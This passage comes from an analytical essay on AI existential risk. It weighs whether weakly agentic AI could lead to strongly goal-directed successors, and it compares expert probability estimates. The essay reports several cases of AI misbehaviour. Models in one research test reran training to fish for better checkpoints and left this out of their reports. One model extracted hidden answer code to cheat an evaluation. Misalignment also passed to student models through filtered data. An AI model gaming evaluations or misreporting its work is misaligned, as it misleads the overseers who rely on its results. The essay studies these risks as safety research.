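The last of these failures looks like weak agency. A strongly goal-directed researcher whose approach had failed would look for another while there was still time and money. If good research requires such persistence, weakly agentic AI can take over much of the engineering, but people will have to keep directing the research. Full automation would then require a strongly goal-directed system, which would give developers who wanted it a reason to build one.

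Scaffolding, the software around a model, might supply the persistence instead. A reader commenting on the article by Kirgis and colleagues pointed out that tasks such as managing a budget and deciding when to stop exploring may depend on this software as much as on the model. Poor judgement about which data to trust would be harder to fix with better software.

The evidence is less informative about tool-like AI. GPT-5.6 Sol is hardly tool-like, since it took part in the Hugging Face attack, and the Anthropic figures come from a company whose models can work through long tasks alone. Those figures show that AI can do a great deal of research without any model having a persistent goal of its own, but a chatbot that only answered questions would surely speed up research less. Step 2 of the argument is therefore well supported for patchily agentic systems and less so for tools.

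### Developers who build agents on purpose

The simplest way for weakly agentic AI to produce a dangerous successor is for its developers to ask it to build one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It plans to have people supervise this system, and its staff still decide which ideas to pursue and which systems to release. But an automated researcher that could run a project for months would have to keep pursuing an objective, recover from failures and find new approaches. The first strongly goal-directed system might therefore be a research tool that the company never sells.

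In this case, the weakly agentic AI mainly affects the timing. If strongly goal-directed AI were five years away at the old pace of research, working at a steady twice that pace would shorten the wait to two and a half years. Across METR's range of estimates, the wait would be between about 20 months and four and a half years.

The pace of AI progress may not stay constant. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with the difference plausibly due to AI. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. Cotra did not work on METR's investigation or see the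 unredacted report.

AI progress compounds only if each improvement makes the next one come faster. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow such growth eventually, but consider the timing unknown. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Kirgis and colleagues argue that if progress depends on the kind of research their agents did badly, even a hundredfold speed-up elsewhere will have little effect. The naive extrapolation also assumes that gains on well-defined tasks carry over to everything else, which the two failed research tests give reason to doubt.

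### Traits that pass from one model to the next

A successor could also inherit traits that its developers did not choose. Companies train new models partly on text that older models wrote, and *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that removing harmful content from such text can fail to prevent this.

Researchers instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers in the right format. The researchers then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards, although the data never mentioned owls.

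The same thing happened with misalignment, a more worrying trait. The researchers made a teacher misaligned by training it to write insecure code, as Betley and colleagues had done, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. Students trained on the remaining output gave misaligned answers to almost 10 percent of a set of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students whose teachers were not misaligned. AI classifiers could not reliably detect the trait in the data.

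The transfer generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models, so the numbers probably contain no hidden message that any reader could learn. The explanation lies in how training changes a network. Training a teacher shifts its internal settings by some amount, which we can call *t*. Its outputs then differ slightly from those of the original model, even on unrelated subjects. A student with the same original settings learns to copy these outputs, and this shifts its settings by *s*. For small shifts, the two are related by

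*s · t = (learning rate) × (size of the change in the teacher's outputs)² ≥ 0*

The product on the left is positive when the two shifts point in broadly the same direction. Since a square cannot be negative, copying the teacher on any subject moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways. Cloud and colleagues prove a version of this result for a single small training step. Real training takes many larger steps, so the result helps explain the experiments but does not guarantee that a trait will pass on.

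This is a plausible way for an existing fault to survive into later models. It explains less well how weakly agentic AI could produce a strongly goal-directed successor, because a student that becomes more like its teacher does not acquire a goal that the teacher lacks. Something else would have to strengthen the trait in each generation. Reinforcement learning could do this if the trait raised scores. Anthropic has warned that rare misalignment could compound when AI builds its own successors, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them", as quoted by The Decoder. A trait that appeared in one use in a million and became three times as common with each generation would appear in more than half of all uses after 12 generations. If it instead became a tenth less common with each generation, it would slowly disappear.

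Developers can reduce the danger by generating training data with an unrelated model, or by testing the successor itself instead of relying on checking its data. The experiments were also unusually favourable to transfer, since the students trained on the output of a single teacher that had deliberately been given a strong trait. A large mixture of human and AI text might dilute the effect.

### Safety research that looks sound and is not

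Weakly agentic AI could also help make a successor dangerous by doing bad safety research. A developer might be willing to build a strongly goal-directed system only after finding a way to test it for harmful goals. If AI designed the test, ran it and wrote up the results, a mistake could make the developer more confident than the evidence justified.

The models in Owen and Bye's test produced misleading research without any apparent plan to mislead. When they made no progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually make a useless method look better. Both recognised in their records that this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 wrote that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both reports described their methods in detail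 without making clear that the methods did little or were not new.

Sol had already behaved similarly. METR (2026) tested Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model METR had previously evaluated with the same standard software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

The same habit would be more dangerous in a study of hidden goals. An AI doing the research might try 20 versions of a test and report only one that the new system passed. If each version had a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous system, and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 64 percent. An AI with no goal beyond finishing the assignment could write such a report, which could be accurate about that one test and still be badly misleading.

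People can check the work, but Owen and Bye think all of it would need careful checking, which removes part of the benefit of using AI. Other AI systems may be able to help with the checking. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, automated reviews raised many of the problems that human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of fixing the problems, but a human manager could insist on fixes.

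Mistakes in safety research are especially hard to detect because there may be no early result that reveals them. A model trained with a failed new method will score badly within days, but if a test for hidden goals doesn't work, a dangerous system and a safe one may both pass, and the difference may appear only after release.

### Whether weak agency could last

Strongly goal-directed successors are still not inevitable, because people choose which systems to build. They could use weakly agentic AI for medicine, engineering and science without asking it to help build an agent. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose research figures appear here, both leave room for restraint even as they automate their research. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wants the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. OpenAI writes that people should not necessarily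 pursue rapid self-improvement, despite the benefits of automated research.

Grace suggests that restraint might not have to overcome much demand. She expects users to prefer predictable systems. She also points out that the forces pushing AI towards goal-directedness have finite strength, and that disaster requires a certain degree of goal-directedness. Nobody has measured how strong those forces are or what degree is dangerous. The market might stop well short of the dangerous level, or take so long to reach it that people have ample time to prepare.

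This is a good objection to treating every incentive for agency as proof of eventual catastrophe. It is less persuasive about research tools that companies build for themselves, because those tools don't have to appeal to customers. A company racing to improve its models may prefer a system that directs its own work to a predictable one. A preference shared by most users also cannot keep AI weakly agentic if a single developer can ignore it.

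#### Doing the safety research first

Perhaps people could use weakly agentic systems to help make their strongly agentic successors safe. This is one intended use of Scientist AI, Bengio's design for a predictor without goals, and OpenAI hopes that automated research will help with alignment.

Whether this works depends on whether AI speeds up safety research more than it speeds up research toward strongly goal-directed AI. In a hypothetical case, without this speedup, strongly goal-directed AI would be six years away and reliable methods for making it safe would be ten years away.

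| Speed-up of work on agents | Speed-up of safety research | Strong agents arrive | Safety methods arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6 years | 10 years |
| 2 times | 2 times | 3 years | 5 years |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 years | 5 years |
| 2 times | 4 times | 3 years | 2.5 years |

An equal speed-up does not change which arrives first, but it narrows the gap between them from four years to two. Laws and institutions do not speed up along with the research, so governments would have less time to respond.

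The third row describes a realistic danger because current AI does best on tasks with checkable answers. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of making existing AI systems faster and cheaper, where AI has progressed quickly because results are easy to measure. Some safety research also has easily measured results, such as improving a filter's success rate against known attacks. But deciding whether a test would reveal a hidden goal is closer to the open-ended research that their agents did badly. Reaching the outcome in the fourth row would probably require developers to devote a large share of their AI systems and computing power to safety and delay some work on agents. They could do this, and it would be easier while AI had no goals of its own to protect.

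### A dependence that moves to a later system

Misuse and accidents could cause a catastrophe even if no AI ever became strongly goal-directed. The successor route is different, because its final step is the standard argument. Its probability is a product of two factors:

*chance that weakly agentic AI leads to a strongly goal-directed successor × chance that this successor causes a catastrophe*

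This route gives a reason to expect that the agency premise will become true of later systems, even if it is false of today's. It does not show that the risk remains without strong agency, because if systems stay weakly agentic, the first factor is zero.

All the objections to the standard argument also apply to the second factor. Someone who agrees with Thorstad that having goals does not usually lead to seeking catastrophic amounts of power has no reason to change their mind just because AI wrote much of the successor's code. However, inherited faults and bad safety research could increase the second factor by giving the successor a worse goal or leading people to trust it too soon.

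Two people can therefore agree that present AI is weakly agentic and still disagree about premise 3. In 2022, Grace guessed that training at that time produced something closer to a bundle of reflexes than to a utility maximizer, but added that "present systems aren't the concern". Anyone defending the premise has to explain what would stop every capable developer from using weakly agentic systems to build strongly agentic ones, and for how long.

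Faulty safety research is the one part of this route that can do harm without a strongly goal-directed successor. If an AI wrongly certified the software that runs a power grid, the grid could fail even though nothing in it had a goal. People could correct this as they would any other accident, unless they relied on the same faulty research to find the cause.

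## How probability estimates change with the agency premise

A sceptic and a worried researcher can agree that less agentic AI would be safer and still disagree about whether it would cut the risk by a tenth or almost eliminate it. Carlsmith made part of this disagreement calculable by giving a probability for each of his six premises, assuming in each case that the earlier ones are true. Multiplying them gives the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070:

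*65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%*

In May 2022, a year after publishing the report, he raised the total to more than 10 percent but left the six original figures in place. He calls all these numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent.

### Lowering the incentives premise

Carlsmith's second premise, that there will be strong incentives to build powerful agentic systems, is the closest of his six to the agency premise. He uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and can only make flammable ones efficiently, there are incentives to build flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer fire-resistant ones. The premise could therefore be true even if no customer wanted an agent, as long as the best training methods kept producing agents.

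Carlsmith gives the premise an 80 percent chance of being true. The other 20 percent mostly covers the possibility that planning and strategic awareness are less useful than they seem. Collections of specialised systems, or neural networks that don't plan in the relevant sense, might do most of the work instead. Someone who finds this likely might give the premise only 20 percent. If the other five figures stay the same, the overall estimate falls to about 1.3 percent.

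Carlsmith's probabilities for the other five premises multiply to about 6.4 percent, so the total is about 6.4 percent times the probability assigned to the incentives premise. Raising that probability to 100 percent would increase his original total by little more than one percentage point.

However, the later figures assume strong incentives and might change without them. In a shorter version of the argument, Carlsmith drops the incentives premise and lowers the probability that safe systems are much harder to build from 40 to 35 percent, because developers with little reason to want such systems would be less tempted by flawed ones. He also notes that someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, a risk left out when the premises' probabilities are multiplied.

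### High incentives and a low total

In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, to review Carlsmith's report. The forecaster Eli Lifland had reviewed it separately. The group and Lifland each gave the incentives premise a probability of 90 percent, but their overall estimates differ by a factor of 30.

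| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 75% |
| Some seek power with very large effects | 65% | 25% | 90% |
| This permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 5% | 80% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% |
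| Total | 5% | 1% | 30% |
| Total with incentives at 20% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 7% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. The largest gap is on permanent disempowerment, where their figure is an eighth of his. They mostly expected agentic AI but doubted that it would permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith did not revise his estimates much towards theirs, partly because superforecasters have less of a track record on questions about the distant future.

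(The superforecasters' six figures multiply to only 0.2 percent, not 1 percent. A group's combined answers on each premise need not multiply to its combined answer on the total.)

Thorstad, another reviewer, gave the incentives premise a probability of 20 percent. But his overall estimate was 0.00002 percent, mainly because he gave 0.1 percent to the claim that safe systems are much harder to build and 0.5 percent to permanent disempowerment. Raising his incentives figure to 80 percent would leave the overall estimate below one in a million. The agency premise changes the estimate most for people who already think that a strongly goal-directed system would probably be dangerous.

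### Adding the other routes

Carlsmith's product covers only catastrophes in which AI seeks power because of problems with its objectives. He explicitly excludes cases in which AI empowers the wrong people or fails disastrously without seeking power. If the incentives premise had a probability of zero, the product would also be zero, even if a terrorist group were about to release a pathogen designed with a chatbot's help.

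A fuller calculation considers both possibilities:

*total risk = P(A) × r_A + (1 − P(A)) × r_N*

P(A) is the probability that the agency premise is true. The risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by any route is r_A if the premise is true and r_N if it is false, and all three figures must cover the same period. Since one strongly goal-directed system might be enough, it makes sense to count the premise as true if any sufficiently capable one appears during that period. A dangerous successor to today's models would then contribute to r_A, while a composite system that people build from weakly agentic AI would contribute to r_N.

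The following figures are illustrative. They set r_A at 10 percent and show what happens when P(A) falls from 90 to 30 percent.

| r_N | Total if P(A) is 90% | Total if P(A) is 30% | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 3% | Two thirds |
| 2% | 9.2% | 4.4% | About half |
| 4% | 9.4% | 5.8% | Just over a third |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | None |

The formula can also be written as *r_N + P(A) × (r_A − r_N)*. If r_N is the smaller of the two risks, the total cannot fall below it. With r_N at 4 percent, for example, the total would be at least 4 percent even if AI were proven never to become strongly goal-directed. The argument for negligible risk therefore requires a very low r_N as well as a low P(A).

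#### Why r_A includes misuse

Risks other than an AI takeover count toward both r_A and r_N, because people could still misuse AI and have accidents and wars in a world where some AI was strongly goal-directed. r_A is therefore more than the risk of a takeover. The probabilities of Carlsmith's last four premises multiply to 9.9 percent, which is close to the figure in the table but covers only takeover.

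Suppose that an AI takeover has a 10 percent chance if the agency premise is true and no chance otherwise, and that the other routes have a combined chance of 4 percent either way. If takeover and the other routes are independent, r_A is

*1 − (0.90 × 0.96) = 13.6%*

Lowering P(A) from 90 to 30 percent then cuts the total risk from 12.6 to 6.9 percent. Leaving misuse out of r_A would give a fall from 9.4 to 5.8 percent, which understates both the total risk and how much weaker agency reduces it. If the takeover risk were only 3 percent, the same mistake would make strongly goal-directed AI look safer than weakly agentic AI, because misuse would be counted only for the weakly agentic AI.

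Misuse need not be equally likely on both sides, because strong agency makes it easier in some respects and harder in others.

### What experts assign to each kind of scenario

Lifland is unusual in giving a figure for the wider risk. He put existential catastrophe through the six premises at 30 percent and any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35 to 40 percent. The extra 5 to 10 points cover misuse and accidents, but also power-seeking that doesn't fit the premises, so they are not an estimate of r_N. Three expert surveys provide some evidence about the routes, though none collected estimates of r_A and r_N.

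#### AI safety researchers in 2020

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021) contacted 135 researchers working on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate the probability of each of five scenarios and of "other scenarios". Readers can use the descriptions to sort the scenarios by whether they need strongly goal-directed AI.

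| Scenario | What happens | Needs strongly goal-directed AI? |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with hostile goals quickly takes over | Yes |
| Christiano's influence-seekers | Training accidentally produces many systems that seek influence | Yes |
| Christiano's easily measured goals | AI pursues poor measures of what people want | Disputed |
| War | People fight a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI | No |
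| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe | No |

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the mean was between 15 and 18 percent. War and misuse together therefore got about as much weight as the two scenarios that clearly need strongly goal-directed AI. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20 percent. The median respondent gave the three scenarios in which AI itself takes control a combined 50 percent.

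Many researchers expected a catastrophe to have a cause other than hostile superintelligence, even though their community had formed largely around that worry. More than two thirds said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since joining the field, but some may have done so only because they had come to expect another catastrophe first.

But respondents gave these shares on the assumption that a catastrophe occurs, so someone who thinks the total risk is one in a thousand can give the same shares as someone who thinks it is one in two. We also can't estimate r_N from the misuse share without a further assumption, because a respondent may expect people to misuse strongly goal-directed AI. For example, if someone puts the total risk at 10 percent, assigns 30 percent of it to war and misuse, and thinks these catastrophes are equally likely with weakly agentic AI,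 then their r_N is at least about 3 percent.

The respondents were also unsure of their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die). For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 percent or more. The definition of an AI catastrophe caused some confusion. It included any disaster that people could have avoided by handling AI differently, so a nuclear war could count because nobody had built an AI that would have prevented it. That may have inflated the figure for war.

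#### A Delphi study in 2025

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts for probabilities that do not assume a catastrophe. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and can then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts took part in up to three rounds. The experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from each of 24 kinds of risk, first if governments and companies carried on as usual and then if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

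| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

The estimate for AI pursuing its own goals, the row closest to the standard argument, is no higher than the estimates for people using AI as a weapon or gaining too much power from it. The category of dangerous capabilities includes both kinds of risk, because such capabilities could do harm through human attackers, misaligned AI or accidents. With mitigations, the experts thought AI was less likely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing its own goals than through environmental damage, which they put at 12 percent.

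The study's threshold for catastrophe was low. A financial loss of more than $100 billion counted, as did more than a million deaths. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, so a disaster on that scale would qualify. The study therefore provides evidence about large harms in the near future but little about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent for 2030.

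The rows cannot be added together because one disaster could belong to several categories. Small differences between rows mean little, because experts rated only the risks they knew about, so a different set of people produced each row, and because the plausible range for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15 to 27.5 percent. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

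#### AI researchers in general

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the three surveys, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. These researchers build AI rather than study its risks. About half of them rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Some 73 percent thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the same share said this of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by extreme concern. But concern reflects severity as well as likelihood, and the top scenario was false information such as deepfakes, which hardly anyone expects to end humanity.

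The same researchers also estimated the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, each answering one of three versions of the question. For the version about AI advances in general, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Another version covered only cases caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. This narrower event cannot be more likely, yet 51 percent of those who saw this version gave a probability of at least 10 percent, compared with 47 percent for the general version. The difference is small and the groups were separate, but subtracting one answer from the other would still be a poor way to estimate the risk from misuse.

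One question came close to asking about the agency premise. Researchers judged how likely at least some leading AI systems in 2043 were to have each of 11 traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median rating was below an even chance. This isn't an estimate of P(A), since a system can be strongly goal-directed without seeking power, but it suggests that in 2023 many AI researchers doubted a step that the standard argument needs. They answered before agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, and might answer differently now.

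Some individual estimates from 2026 are much higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These are overall estimates, so they don't show how much risk would remain if AI were only weakly agentic.

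### Whether beliefs about agency explain the disagreement

People who picture AI as a tool seem to worry less about catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they clustered around two views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe under several scenarios, associates low estimates with the tool view and high estimates with the agent view.

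But each label combines two beliefs, one about whether AI is controllable and one about whether it is a tool. Someone could expect controllable agents, as LeCun does, and the same paper lists his estimate as zero. The clusters therefore do not show that changing a person's mind about agency alone would change their estimate by much.

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked more closely at the causes of disagreement. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and debate. By the end, the median worried participant gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12 percent. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100.

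The gap came partly from disagreement about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction. The groups also disagreed about when AI would far surpass humans in every domain, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. Only the disagreement about goals directly concerns agency. When the question covered a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the medians were much closer, at 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the sceptics.

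### Objections to multiplying premises

The sceptics in that project tended to distrust arguments with many steps, since each step is another place for the argument to fail. Some of Carlsmith's reviewers objected instead that splitting an argument into many steps makes its conclusion look less likely than it is.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the total above 77 percent and objected to both the numbers and the method. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so each added premise tends to lower the product. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90 percent cannot get a total higher than 53 percent from six premises, or 35 percent from ten, however strong the evidence. Soares thinks it is more natural to list everything that has to go right for humanity to survive. The same reluctance would then lower the estimate of survival.

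Lifland objects that Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to picture particular systems and ask whether they would disempower humanity. Lifland would rather ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody will release a dangerous system, because the risk grows with the number of people who could build one. If ten developers each have a 95 percent chance of avoiding disaster, independently of one another, the chance that all ten avoid it is about 60 percent.

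People may also forget to update on the earlier premises. Suppose that a catastrophe requires four failures, and that society is equally likely to be careful, with a 20 percent chance of each failure, or careless, with an 80 percent chance. Each failure has an average probability of 50 percent, and multiplying four of these gives 6 percent. The correct answer is

*½ × 0.2⁴ + ½ × 0.8⁴ ≈ 21%*

The first failure is evidence that society is careless, so the later failures should get higher probabilities of about 68, 76 and 79 percent. Carlsmith's figures are meant to include this kind of update, because each assumes that the earlier premises are true. But people may not be able to make such updates reliably for a world they have never seen.

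Carlsmith anticipated much of this criticism. He rewrote the argument with three premises, and then as a list of ways things could go well, and got about 5 percent each time. He admits that this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also points out that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen. His total is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, and he would add a percentage point or two for cases the premises don't cover.

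The objections give good reasons to suspect that the product is too low, but they don't support any particular higher number. They also apply to r_A and r_N if someone calculates either one from a chain of steps. For example, an estimate of the risk from engineered pathogens could be too low for the same reasons.

### Correlated routes

Correlation between routes has the opposite effect, lowering the chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe. If misuse, accidents and market competition each had a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 8.7 percent if they were independent. If they all depended on the same failure of government and always occurred together, it would be 3 percent. Adding separate estimates for each route can therefore make r_N too high, just as multiplying premises can make the risk from one route too low.

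The routes can also affect one another. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that multiplying factors such as capability, autonomy and access into a single estimate would hide important differences between routes, because a factor essential to one may hardly matter to another. Blocking one route reduces the total risk less if other routes share its causes or take its place. An anonymous reviewer of Carlsmith's report suggested that an early disaster caused by misuse might even reduce the risk of an AI takeover by frightening governments into acting.

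The two-branch formula still holds, since r_A and r_N are totals that already allow for any overlap. But changing only P(A) can give the wrong total, because the reason that AI is weakly agentic may also affect r_N. If governments keep AI weakly agentic through strict licensing and inspection, they will probably prevent some misuse too, and r_N might be 1 percent instead of 4. With r_A at 10 percent and P(A) at 30 percent, the total would then be 3.7 percent. If AI is weakly agentic only because customers prefer it, r_N stays at 4 percent and the total is 5.8 percent.
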